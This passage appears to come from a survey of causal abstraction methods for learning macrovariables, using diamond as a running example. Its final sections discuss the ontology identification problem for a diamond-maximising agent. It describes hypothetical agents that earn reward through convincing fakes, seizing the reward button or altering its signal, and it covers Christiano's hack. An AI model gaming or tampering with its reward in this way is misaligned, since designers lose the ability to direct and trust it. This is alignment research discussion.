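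The theorem also leaves open which summary of a block to use. Zaghw and colleagues show that two summaries with the same fibres differ only in the names of their values. Summaries with different fibres, such as D, T and N for the toy atom, are different concepts, and a change of coordinates preserves all three. Block-identifiability can therefore show that the four bonds belong together without showing that diamond is the right summary of them.

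### Moving an edit from one network to another

Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on artificial data. Each example mixed two pairs of hidden numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂), into ten observed numbers. The two concepts were s₁ and s₂, while u₁ and u₂ were details that the high-level model left out. The researchers trained one reference autoencoder and ten further ones, each with two blocks of two coordinates, and then moved interventions between them as follows:

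1. Use labelled examples to find out which block of the reference network carries which concept, and fit a simple formula that reads the concept from the block.
2. To give a concept a new value, move its block to the nearest point where the formula gives that value, and leave the other block alone.
3. Translate the edited block into the coordinates of another network. Fit the translation beforehand by feeding both networks the same inputs.
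4. Decode the result and compare it with the exact data that would arise if only the chosen concept had changed.

The nearest-point rule in step 2 is necessary because many settings of a block share the same value of s₁. The high-level model specifies the target fibre, but not which point in it to choose.

The team kept only the autoencoders that rebuilt their inputs with a normalised error of at most 0.01, where always guessing the average would give an error of 1. The reference network and four of the ten others met this threshold. The remaining six had errors of about 0.1.

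| | Error when rebuilding unedited data | Error after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Four other networks | About 0.008 | 0.009 to 0.012 |

Every transported edit therefore had a normalised error of at most 0.012, based on 5,000 cases per concept. Much of this error was present before any edit. The team set its thresholds for success before the run, which makes the result more convincing.

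The experiment was still an easy test. The networks had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the team used the true concept values as labels to find the concepts. More than half of the additional networks were excluded before the edits began, so the result applies to networks that trained well. The hidden numbers were also independent of one another, so a good edit of s₁ only had to leave s₂ unchanged. If s₁ had caused s₂, the edit would have had to produce the right change in s₂. Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment neither shows that the networks form an exact abstraction nor provides a general method for finding one.

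Zaghw and colleagues' theorem about blocks covers only models without randomness, and it takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. They list recovering both from data, and extending the theorem to models with randomness, among the main open problems. Progress on these might let a designer combine it with Li and colleagues' theorem about which factors a learner can't separate. The designer could use Li's theorem to find the blocks and Zaghw's to show that the scrambled coordinates inside them are harmless.

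### Coarser graphs of measured variables

A similar question arises when researchers can measure all the low-level variables but have too many of them. Someone who records thousands of genes may want a causal graph with ten groups. Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, study which groupings make sense. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without cycles.)

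A grouping is a valid coarsening if the graph between the groups still has no cycles. A row of four dominoes, each of which knocks over the next, can be divided into groups in 15 ways, but only eight are valid because each group must consist of consecutive dominoes. If dominoes 1 and 3 formed a group without domino 2, the group would be both a cause and an effect of domino 2.

Madaleno and colleagues prove that the valid coarsenings of any causal graph form a lattice, so any two have a unique finest common coarsening and a unique coarsest common refinement. In the domino example, one researcher might group 3 with 4 and another might group 1 with 2. The finest graph that coarsens both of theirs has two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The coarsest graph that keeps every distinction either of them made has four separate dominoes. Both researchers' groupings are valid, since every probability distribution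 that fits the detailed graph also fits all of its coarsenings.

Experimental data determine one particular coarsening. Madaleno and colleagues group variables that have the same intervened ancestors, where a variable's ancestors are itself and everything upstream of it, and an intervened ancestor is one that some experiment changed directly. Suppose variables 1 and 2 both affect variable 3, which affects variable 4, and one experiment changes variable 1 while another changes variable 2. Variables 3 and 4 respond to both experiments, so they merge, while 1 and 2 stay separate.

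Researchers can determine the coarse graph without knowing which variable each experiment targeted, as long as they know which data came from which experiment. They compare each variable's distribution in each experiment with its distribution when nobody intervenes. The proof that this works assumes that each intervention changes the distribution of every variable downstream of it, and that the independences between groups match the arrows between them. These independence assumptions can fail inside a group.

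When each experiment has a single target, the approach of Madaleno and colleagues produces the same groups as the theorem of Li and colleagues. Madaleno and colleagues ask which visible variables respond to each intervention, using unmatched measurements. Li and colleagues use matched pairs to ask which hidden factors stay the same. The agreement is encouraging because the two settings are different.

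Other kinds of evidence produce other coarsenings. Madaleno and colleagues illustrate two of them with a graph of five numbered variables. The graph could describe a simplified diamond press, in which a thermostat controls the temperature, temperature and pressure both affect how much diamond forms, and the amount of diamond affects the product's hardness. The table also shows the result of applying their rule for experiments to this graph.

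| Evidence | Groups |
|---|---|
| Which pairs of variables are related, without experiments | {thermostat, temperature}, {pressure}, {diamond, hardness} |
| All independences, including those that hold once other variables are known, without experiments | {thermostat, temperature}, {pressure}, {diamond}, {hardness} |
| An experiment on pressure | {thermostat, temperature}, {pressure, diamond, hardness} |
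| Separate experiments on temperature and pressure | {thermostat}, {temperature}, {pressure}, {diamond, hardness} |

The two experiments separate the thermostat from the temperature but not diamond from hardness. The full set of observed independences does the reverse, so neither grouping is finer than the other. In this graph, combining the two kinds of evidence separates all five variables.

Under this rule, another experiment that changed the amount of diamond would not separate the two variables, because hardness would change too. The experiment would have to change hardness without changing the amount of diamond, for instance by adding a different hard material.

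Madaleno and colleagues also tested their approach on a laboratory device with coloured lights and polarising filters, using 20 variables whose causal graph was already known. When they kept each experiment separate, they recovered the correct eight groups and 80 per cent of the arrows between them, with no false arrows. When they pooled the experiments into two types, one for colour and one for polarisation, they got four groups, with one variable in the wrong group. Pooling also merged the three colours of light into a single variable.

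### What "the true variable" can mean

Li and colleagues argue that the coarse model shared by every model that fits the data is in some sense the "real" ground truth, because it is the simplest account of what the data support. Calling it "real" is reasonable if the claim comes with a list of interventions. In the kitchen example, "water and steam" is the true variable relative to the three original kinds of intervention, but not once somebody can adjust the fan alone.

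Defining the true variables as those that would remain after every physically possible intervention favours ever finer descriptions. If somebody can change each bond separately, four bond variables replace diamond, and interventions on electrons might in turn replace the bonds with finer variables. Neither diamond nor temperature would ever count as a true variable. Nobody could apply this standard anyway, since nobody has a complete list of possible interventions.

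There are true variables at many levels of detail. Under the grouping rules of both theorems, new kinds of intervention can split a group, but they can't merge two groups or move a variable from one group to another. If the assumptions hold, a coarse model that was right for the old interventions remains a valid summary of the finer model that replaces it. For example, someone who treats water and steam as one variable misses a distinction but is still correct to draw a causal arrow from the flame to that variable.

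People's abilities and interests affect the groups only through the choice of interventions. Two laboratories that run the same experiments must find the same groups if they have enough data and the assumptions hold. If their experiments differ, they can find different groups without either having made a mistake, and they can use the lattice to combine what they know.

The same applies to a designer and an agent. An agent that can manipulate single atoms may need much finer variables than the designer has used. If their models both fit the interventions the designer knows about, the models should share her coarse groups, and the agent's extra distinctions would fall within those groups.

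Even then, the designer would not have found the concept of diamond, because all these results concern which variables belong together, and none determines which settings of a group to treat as the same. A learner might discover that the four bonds form a block, but the block has 16 microstates, and somebody still has to decide whether the concept should separate one of them from the other fifteen. The abstract invariance condition can rule out some options once there is a list of effects to predict. Otherwise the designer needs labelled examples, like those Zaghw and colleagues used to look for s₁ and s₂ in their networks.

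## Whether macrovariables can be learned from low-level data

Suppose a designer cannot define diamond but knows that it scratches glass. She could set up each microstate in turn, record how often a scratch follows, and group the microstates with the same scratch frequency. This is the idea behind causal feature learning, which *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced for images.

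In the toy model of the carbon atom, this recipe finds D, because only the all-bonded microstate scratches glass. A different effect would give a different variable. If the designer recorded whether the atom conducts, the four microstates with three bonds would form one group and the other twelve another, so diamond would be grouped with atoms that have no bonds. In a model with other elements, scratching would not single out diamond either, because cubic boron nitride also scratches glass.

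### Seeing a picture and changing it

Chalupka and colleagues put two pictures i and j in the same causal class if showing either one has the same effect on a target Y:

P(Y | do(I = i)) = P(Y | do(I = j)).

Testing every picture is impossible, since even a 10 by 10 grid of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. Observational data are easier to collect. Without the intervention, the same rule puts pictures i and j in the same observational class if P(Y | I = i) = P(Y | I = j). This is similar to how Shalizi and Crutchfield group pasts into causal states. But if something hidden affects both the picture and the target, the observational classes may not reflect the picture's causal effect on the target.

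The paper's running example uses pictures with vertical and horizontal bars. To make it concrete, suppose a pigeon sees the picture and may peck. Two hidden switches are each on half the time, independently of each other. With both off, the chance of pecking is 0.1. The first switch adds a vertical bar and also releases grain, and the grain raises the chance by 0.3. The second adds a horizontal bar, and the sight of this bar raises the chance by 0.5.

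| Picture | Chance of pecking when the switches produce the picture | Chance of pecking when somebody draws the picture |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Drawing a vertical bar does not release any grain, so it does not affect the pigeon. The pictures therefore fall into four observational classes but only two causal classes, those with a horizontal bar and those without.

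The causal coarsening theorem generalises this pattern. Almost all models that produce a given set of observational classes have causal classes that are unions of those observational classes. The observational classes may therefore be finer than necessary, but they almost never combine cases that have different effects. An experimenter can test one picture from each observational class and merge the classes that have the same effect, so four experiments are enough for the pigeon.

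The theorem covers "almost all" cases because exact coincidences can make it fail. If the grain and the horizontal bar each raised the chance of pecking by 0.4, pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar would have the same observed chance, 0.5. They would be in the same observational class, even though drawing the vertical bar gives 0.3 and drawing the horizontal bar gives 0.7. The proof shows that the theorem fails only if the model's probabilities satisfy an additional polynomial equation, which almost no choice of probabilities does. With limited data, however, a near coincidence can also lead to grouping pictures that have different effects.

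Chalupka and colleagues also show how to keep information that predicts the target but doesn't affect it. They define a second variable, the spurious correlate, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. In the pigeon example, the spurious correlate is the vertical bar. Together, the two variables predict the target as well as the whole picture does, and no summary with less information predicts it as well.

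### Rediscovering El Niño

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to Pacific climate data. The data covered the equatorial region from 1979 to 2014 on a grid of 9 by 55 points. They included 13,140 maps of west-to-east wind, each averaged over a week, and 13,140 maps of sea surface temperature for the same weeks. The data came from a climate model fitted to the available measurements, so some values were estimates for places and times without measurements.

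The team grouped both the causes (wind maps) and the effects (temperature maps). Two temperature maps belong together if every wind map makes them equally probable. The algorithm had four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. Cluster the predictions, so that wind maps with similar predicted temperatures share a state.
3. For each temperature map, measure how close it is to the maps that occurred with each wind state. Short distances suggest that the map is common under that wind.
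4. Cluster the temperature maps by these distances.

The first two steps are an imperfect shortcut, because two winds can lead to the same average temperatures but different probabilities of extreme ones. The team judged this a smaller risk than estimating probabilities badly for maps with hundreds of numbers.

The algorithm received no information about when El Niños had occurred. When the team set it to find four wind states and four temperature states, one temperature state closely matched El Niño and another matched La Niña, its cold counterpart. Climate scientists define both by how far the temperature in one part of the Pacific departs from normal. About 75 per cent of the maps in the El Niño state were more than 0.5°C above normal for the time of year, and about 85 per cent of those in the La Niña state were more than 0.5°C below. The match with strong El Niños, which are more than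 1.5°C above normal, is less clear because the paper gives the share as over 50 per cent in one place and about 25 per cent in another.

The El Niño state occurred only when the wind along the equator was unusually westerly, and it occurred about a quarter of the time under those conditions. This fits the usual account, in which weaker winds from the east let warm water stay near South America.

Two comparisons suggest that the relation between wind and temperature was essential to identifying El Niño. Ordinary clustering of the temperature maps identified El Niño less precisely, even with 16 clusters. Shuffling the dates so that winds no longer matched temperatures made the El Niño state disappear, and all four wind states then predicted nearly the same temperatures. With the original dates and more states, the algorithm still found El Niño but divided it into smaller groups.

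This is good evidence that causal feature learning can find a variable that scientists already use, but weaker evidence that the variable is causal. The data contain no interventions, and sea temperatures also affect the wind, but the coarsening theorem assumes no feedback. Because of these problems, which Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge, they go too far in claiming that the theorem guarantees the same effect for any two wind maps in one state. They suggest changing the winds in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the weekly averages overlap and El Niño returns only every three to seven years.

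The team also chose the region, the two quantities and the direction of causation. These choices did not guarantee success. Chalupka and colleagues point out that if the probabilities were arbitrary, two low-level states would almost never have exactly the same effects, and every state would need its own class. Scientists who use macrovariables therefore assume that their subject is unusually orderly, at least approximately.

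### Starting from a target in a simulation

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) had already tested causal feature learning on simulated recordings of a neuron. The algorithm recovered the intended macrovariables, whereas clustering the recordings would have split each true class in half. Simulations are convenient because researchers can intervene on them as often as they like.

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, also use simulations and a known target. A scientist picks a quantity to explain, and their method learns a smaller causal model of what affects it. The interventions are shifts, which add an amount to a variable but leave its usual causes in place. For example, if the target is 2X₁ + X₂, raising X₁ by 1 has the same effect as raising X₂ by 2, so the variable 2X₁ + X₂ summarises both. Kekić and colleagues prove an identifiability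 result for shift interventions and demonstrate the method on toy examples and mechanical systems.

*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes a method that also compresses low-level variables with respect to a target. When the method preserves as much control over the target as possible and allows one value for each causal class, it gives exactly the classes that Chalupka and colleagues defined earlier.

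### Why a learner without a target needs another criterion

Suppose two greenhouses each have a heater, and a greenhouse warms by 2 degrees for each unit of heat its heater produces. If h₁ and h₂ are the heaters' outputs and t₁ and t₂ are the temperatures, then for any weights a and b,

at₁ + bt₂ = 2(ah₁ + bh₂) + noise.

The two weighted sums form a consistent high-level model with one cause and one effect. With a = b = ½ the model describes averages, and with a = 1 and b = 0 it describes only the first greenhouse. Infinitely many other choices of a and b are possible. A learner could even give every low-level state the same high-level value, which would be consistent but useless.

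*Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by scoring a high-level model on its consistency with the low-level model and on how well its variables capture the variation in the low-level variables. The second score excludes useless solutions and resembles principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the data with the most variation. The method assumes linear models and shift interventions, and each low-level variable can contribute to only one high-level variable.

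Variation is a reasonable criterion when nobody knows what matters, but it can favour a less important variable. If the first heater's output varied much more than the second's, ordinary principal component analysis would describe the heaters by the first one alone, even if the second greenhouse held the more valuable plants. If the outputs were independent and varied equally, the method would give no basis for choosing among the weighted sums. For stones, a learner that selected for variation might pick out size or colour before diamond.

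### Using some high-level measurements

A researcher who can measure the high-level variables in a few cases has an easier problem. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, start with a large set of low-level data and a small set that covers both levels. The small set might contain readings from hundreds of sensors in a building together with its average temperature. Their method, Abs-LiNGAM, works as follows:

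1. Use the small data set to learn the formula for each high-level variable.
2. Apply the formulas to the large data set and learn the high-level causal graph.
3. Work out which causal paths between low-level variables this graph rules out.
4. Learn the low-level graph without searching those paths.

The third step relies on a theorem about linear abstractions. One high-level variable directly affects another if and only if every low-level variable in the first one's formula affects at least one in the second's, either directly or through variables that appear in no formula at either level. For example, a heater that warmed none of the rooms could not be part of the "average output" that affects their average temperature. In simulations, Abs-LiNGAM was much faster than learning the low-level graph directly.

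Massidda and colleagues also prove a special case of Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are generally constructive. The conjecture holds when both models and the state map are linear and no causal effects cancel out.

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither interventions nor matched measurements. The method still uses samples from both levels, so somebody must already have chosen the high-level variables. A designer who doesn't know which variable in an agent's world model represents diamond has no high-level samples to use.

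### Factors that carry all the influence

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar assume that low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors, instead of requiring a target or high-level data.

In a simplified chamber for growing diamond, heater power and gas pressure determine the temperature, while gas pressure and methane flow determine the supply of carbon. The temperature affects how brightly the crystal glows, the carbon supply affects how much soot forms, and both affect how fast the crystal grows. Nobody measures the temperature or the carbon supply. The effects among the six measured variables are as follows.

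| | Glow | Growth | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methane flow | No | Yes | Yes |

The table contains seven effects, but two factors explain them all. In general, let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if variable i affects variable j. Let Qᵢₖ be 1 if variable i helps to determine factor k, and let Rⱼₖ be 1 if factor k affects variable j. Then

Aᵢⱼ = 1 if and only if Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for at least one factor k.

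This is a Boolean factorisation of the graph, which is useful when there are far fewer factors than variables. Saulus and colleagues expect such structure among genes and neurons because many of them have similar functions.

The factors form a causal abstraction of the measured variables. The state map computes each factor from the variables that determine it, such as temperature from heater power and gas pressure. The proof compares the two levels under the same noise and the same intervention:

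1. Start with the factors that have no other factors upstream. The variables that determine them depend only on the noise and the intervention, so both levels give these factors the same values.
2. Take a factor whose upstream factors already agree. Each variable that determines it either has a value set by the intervention or depends on those upstream factors and the noise. Both levels therefore give this factor the same value too.
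3. Repeat the second step until no factors remain.

Because the levels agree for every setting of the noise, the result is a uniform transformation.

The intervention map is less simple. Setting the heater power replaces one input to the temperature's formula with a constant, but the temperature still varies with the gas pressure. An engineer could fix the temperature by setting both the heater power and the gas pressure, but the pressure would also affect the carbon supply. The factors can therefore overlap, unlike the variables in a constructive abstraction, but the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can set one factor without changing the others.

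### The anchor condition

Without further assumptions, a learner could split one factor into two and leave every measured variable unchanged. Saulus and colleagues prevent this by requiring every factor to have at least one in-anchor, a variable that contributes only to that factor, and at least one out-anchor, a variable that only that factor affects. In the chamber, heater power and glow are anchors for the temperature, and methane flow and soot are anchors for the carbon supply.

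A learner who knows the table of effects, but not which variables are anchors, can recover the factors in three steps:

1. Keep the rows whose effects do not include all the effects of some smaller row. The row for gas pressure includes all the effects in both of the others, so it goes. The remaining rows show that one factor affects glow and growth, and the other affects growth and soot.
2. Do the same with the columns. The remaining columns, for glow and soot, show that heater power and gas pressure determine one factor, while gas pressure and methane flow determine the other.
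3. Match the results. Heater power affects glow but not soot, so the factor that depends on heater power must be the one that affects glow.

This works in general because a variable that contributes to several factors has all the effects of each factor's in-anchor plus others. Anchors therefore determine the factorisation except for the order of the factors. But anchors do not always exist. For example, if each of three causes affected a different pair of three outcomes, no factorisation with anchors would fit.

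The learner must also get the table of effects from data. Saulus and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Lopez and colleagues that observations can determine the low-level graph if at least two variables contribute to each factor. The result also assumes that there are no hidden common causes outside the model and that the independences in the data match the graph.

Even when the graph is known, it doesn't fully determine the values of the factors. A learner could record the temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit or any other scale that keeps different temperatures distinct, and adjust the other formulas to compensate. If the factors are linear functions of real-valued variables, only their zero and unit are undetermined. A similar result holds when the measured variables are linear functions of the factors.

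### Results on simulated data and small networks

The method trains a model to predict each variable through a few factors, while penalising cycles, missing anchors and unnecessary links. Saulus and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth formulas, a better fit gives a tighter limit on the abstraction's average error.

They tested the method on simulated systems with 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors, using five random graphs for each setting. They scored it by matching the learned factors to the true ones and averaging the correlations between them. The score averaged 0.83 over the 13 settings in which at least one set of formulas was linear.

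This result is weaker than it sounds, because thoroughly mixed factors can also score well. The researchers checked this by randomly rotating the true factors. The table shows results for settings where the factors depended nonlinearly on the variables. In layered systems, each variable could affect only variables in later layers.

| System | Variables and factors | Learned factors | True factors after rotation |
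|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, no noise | 16 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Layered, no noise | 64 and 6 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Not layered, no noise | 16 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Not layered, no noise | 64 and 6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Not layered, with noise | 16 and 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Not layered, with noise | 64 and 6 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The method clearly separated the factors in the second row, but in the third it did little better than a random mixture. When both sets of formulas were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Some drop is expected, because the theory then allows each factor's scale to be distorted. A measure unaffected by such distortions gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

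More encouragingly, models trained on observations alone scored 0.83 on linear systems with 64 variables, about the same as models trained with interventions. The researchers also selected the best training runs by how well they predicted held-out data, without using the true factors. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to do this when disentangling factors in images.

The neural network test used five small networks that decided whether a number below one million was divisible by 6. Each had 96 neurons in three layers and was almost always right. A person might check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the researchers looked for factors that matched these concepts. They recorded 200,000 ordinary runs and another 48,000 in which they changed one neuron. As controls, they used divisibility by 5, 7 and 11.

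| Concept | Best match with a learned factor, allowing for nonlinear relations |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |

The evidence is strong only for evenness. A factor that recorded only whether a number is even would have a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 6, so a score of 0.55 adds little evidence. The sum of the digits scored only slightly higher than divisibility by 5, which the network has no obvious reason to compute. Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match could mean that the method failed or that the network solves the problem in an unexpected way.

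The networks may also violate the method's main assumption. Each neuron affects every neuron in the next layer through a separate weight, so three numbers may not carry all the influence from one layer to the next. The researchers did not test whether changing a learned factor would change a network's answers as predicted. That test would have been more informative than the correlations.

### Both latent factors and summaries

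The temperature in the growth chamber summarizes heater power and gas pressure, and it is also a hidden factor that helps generate glow and growth. Similarly, whether a stone is diamond summarizes facts about its atoms and is also a hidden factor that helps generate a photograph of it.

This agreement between the two views depends on strong assumptions. All influence between measured variables must pass through the factors, and the factors must have no noise of their own. The system must have no feedback, which excludes the Pacific winds and temperatures. The number of factors must also be known, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens when the assumed number is wrong.

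The method also needs measurements of both the causes and the effects of each factor. It might find diamond in a simulation that recorded bonds and scratches, but not in photographs, because the pixels of a photograph do not affect one another. With photographs, the designer would need something like the paired pictures that Brehmer and colleagues used.

Even with the right measurements, the anchors show only which bonds belong to a factor. Like block-identifiability, they don't determine which microstates to treat as the same. Causal feature learning can determine this once somebody has chosen the effects, so the two methods could be useful together.

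### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Target given? | Main restrictions | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning, by Chalupka and colleagues | Low-level causes and effects, plus some experiments | Yes | No feedback | Causal classes are almost always unions of observational ones | Images, simulated neurons, Pacific climate |
| Targeted reduction, by Kekić and colleagues | Simulations with interventions | Yes | Shift interventions | Identifiability under these interventions | Toy and mechanical systems |
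| Unsupervised abstraction, by Zhu and colleagues | Low-level data | No | Linear models and maps, separate groups | The additional score excludes trivial solutions | Experiments with different causal coefficients |
| Abs-LiNGAM, by Massidda and colleagues | Low-level data and a small set covering both levels | No, but high-level variables are | Linear models and maps, noise that does not follow a bell curve | Conditions for a linear abstraction | Simulated data |
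| Factor discovery, by Saulus and colleagues | Low-level data, with or without interventions | No | Few factors, anchors, no feedback | The factor graph, and each factor's values up to zero and unit in linear cases | Simulated data, five small networks |

Researchers can therefore learn macrovariables from low-level data if they supply either a target or strong assumptions about structure. There is little evidence that this works outside simulations. The El Niño study used real measurements, although a climate model had processed them. D'Acunto and colleagues report success on real brain recordings as well as synthetic data, and Xia and Bareinboim tested their projected abstractions on images. In most of the other tests, the researchers built the system themselves and knew which variables the method should find.

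Carbon would be a harder test, partly because a small diamond has vastly more bonds than the 128 variables in the largest simulation by Saulus and colleagues. Their method also gives each factor a fixed list of variables, but atoms in a hot gas keep changing neighbours. Four variables that describe one atom's bonds now may describe its distances from four unrelated atoms a moment later. Attaching variables to places instead of particles would help, as it does for a flowing fluid. Causal feature learning avoids fixed lists by grouping whole microstates, but the learner would have to discover from examples that swapping two identical carbon atoms makes no difference.

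## Keeping track of diamond when the underlying physics changes

A new theory can reveal differences between carbon atoms that looked identical under the old one. Suppose chemists in 1900 had built a diamond maximiser. They knew that atoms bond but not that atoms have nuclei, so they would have written its goal in terms of whole atoms. If the agent later discovered protons and neutrons, the chemists would want it to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and to go on making diamond. Arbital calls the problem of carrying the goal over to the new physics the utility rebinding problem, after the utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet an agent's goal.

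### A goal written for basic atoms

Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, an imaginary version of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it bonds to. A short program can therefore count the type-6 objects that bond to exactly four others. The designers also supply a rule that turns each simulated universe into predictions about the agent's webcam.

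The agent then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits is a universe of classical atoms with an enormous computer in it. This computer simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, though according to Arbital it is not obvious how the agent would behave.

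Adding nuclear universes to the list of hypotheses does not help if the goal is still defined in terms of type-6 objects. Suppose the agent gives nuclear universes a probability of 99.9999 per cent. One plan would make a billion diamonds if the universe is nuclear and none if it is atomic. Another would make two diamonds, only if the universe is atomic. The first plan scores zero because the program finds no type-6 objects in a nuclear universe, while the second scores 0.000002. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, as if it cared only about diamonds whose carbon atoms have no parts.

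A similar problem could arise without any new physics. The technical tutorial *ontology identification* describes a programmer who shows an agent graphite and diamond to find out which parts of its model respond. If the agent then rewrites its model to save computing power, she has to find those parts again. An agent would probably rewrite its model for this reason long before it discovered new physics.

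### Finding diamond in the new model

Arbital and the tutorial propose several ways to find diamond again after such a change, and describe a difficulty with each.

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent priors | Allow only hypotheses in a form that people can read, such as causal networks | The best network might just simulate some other, unreadable program |
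| Reductionist identification | Search for things with the right parts and the right bonds | The designers have to guess how the new model represents carbon |
| Causal identification | Search for the cause of labelled pictures of diamonds | A picture has many causes |
| Questions to programmers | Ask people when several things fit | The agent may no longer know what a programmer is |
| Multi-level maps | Attach the goal to a high-level concept, and update its links to lower levels | Nobody has a formal theory of such maps |
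| Inspection by programmers | Have people find diamond in the model themselves | They have to repeat this after every change |

Reductionist identification is difficult because a description can be too broad or too narrow. The 1900 chemists could have described diamond as "things that bond to four similar things", but this also fits silicon crystals. The tutorial's more detailed description requires six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. This excludes silicon, but it also excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even though Arbital's own definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons.

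With causal identification, the agent has to work out which cause people mean by "diamond". The stone, the light that entered the camera, the geological pressure that formed the stone and the laws of physics all helped to cause a picture of a diamond. The tutorial suggests that several sets of labelled data might narrow this down. For example, pictures of laboratory diamonds would rule out geological pressure, and records of scratches would rule out light. It is an open problem whether any such collection would pick out only diamond, especially once an agent starts maximising whatever the data picked out.

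Arbital also describes a difficulty known as Christiano's hack. An advanced agent might reason that distant superintelligences run many simulations of agents like itself, and that one of these simulations is the most likely cause of its observations. The superintelligences could then influence what the agent counts as diamond by choosing what to simulate.

Asking programmers would avoid some of these mistakes. Arbital prefers this to letting the agent pursue a weighted mixture of all the candidates, particularly if the candidates call for different plans. But if the agent's definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, a change in physics could leave it unable to identify programmers as well as diamond.

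Multi-level maps seem the most promising approach, because the concept of a hard, sparkling material can stay the same while the map's account of atoms changes. The tutorial says nobody has a theory of how to do probability with such maps. Theories of causal abstraction supply part of what is missing by defining when two levels agree, but they don't specify how an agent should update both levels as it learns.

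### Why pictures of diamonds are not enough

De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's possible observations stay the same when it replaces its model of the world. A goal defined over observations, such as "receive pictures of diamonds", therefore never needs translating. But this goal specifies a sensory pattern rather than the material, so a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera would satisfy it.

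Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the same point with an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when she sees an apricot on it. This works while supplying a real apricot is the only way to get the reward. A more capable agent could use a fake that is easier to produce, take over the button, or alter its signal.

The article proposes a toy version of the problem, which nobody had tested when the article was written. In terms of diamond, let E₁ be 1 when a stone is diamond and E₂ be 1 when it is a convincing fake. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that E₂ is always 0 and the reward equals E₁. Once they lift the restriction, the agent can earn rewards more easily with fakes than with diamonds. The aim is to build an agent that uses its new abilities to make more diamonds.

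Arbital discusses two methods. One is to direct the agent at E₁ as a latent cause of its observations. The other is to label some kinds of reward tampering, train the agent to avoid them, and check whether it also avoids new kinds. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says the second method is closer to something people could try with existing tools, but might teach the agent to avoid only its own interference with the signal. If somebody else interfered, he would have more hope for an agent that had correctly identified the cause.

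Both methods face the same difficulty as the theorems about latent factors, because observations that fit both a diamond and a fake cannot show which one the designers meant.

### What each position tells the agent to look for

The four positions on what diamond is lead to different instructions for an agent that has just discovered nuclei:

- If diamond is a latent factor, the agent should look for a node in the new model that helps generate the same photographs and scratches as the old one.
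- If diamond is a causal abstraction, the agent should look for a map from the new microstates to diamond.
- If diamond is a summary that any good modeller would find, the agent should look for a variable that translates between the two models.
- If diamond depends on purpose, the agent should ask the people who set the goal to make a fresh choice wherever the new physics reveals a distinction they had not considered.

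Looking for the node that corresponds to diamond is easiest when the change affects only the lower levels of the model. The discovery of nuclei did not change how stones look in photographs, so a model of how stones produce pictures could stay mostly the same. But a new model may have several nodes that produce the same pictures, or no single node that corresponds to diamond.

A translating variable has a stronger guarantee if it is a natural latent, but only for observations on which the old and new theories agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in advance whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory by looking for natural latents over parts of the world that their current theory predicts correctly. For the 1900 chemists, the structure of a crystal would be a good candidate, since each piece reveals it. The guarantee would not extend to observations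 of radioactivity that their theory predicted incorrectly.

The instruction to look for a map is the most precise, because causal abstraction provides a test of whether the map works.

### Composing two state maps

Let ρ be a state map from nuclear states to atomic states. It replaces each nucleus with its element (carbon for six protons, nitrogen for seven), drops the neutrons and keeps the list of bonds. The old map τ then determines from the atoms whether there is diamond, so the composition τ∘ρ (ρ first, then τ) determines this from the nuclear state.

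In the toy example of a carbon atom and its four neighbours, ρ labels all five atoms as carbon even if three of the nuclei have six neutrons, one has seven and one has eight. If the central atom bonds to all four neighbours, τ then gives D = 1. The 1900 chemists would not need to know about neutrons for their definition to give this answer.

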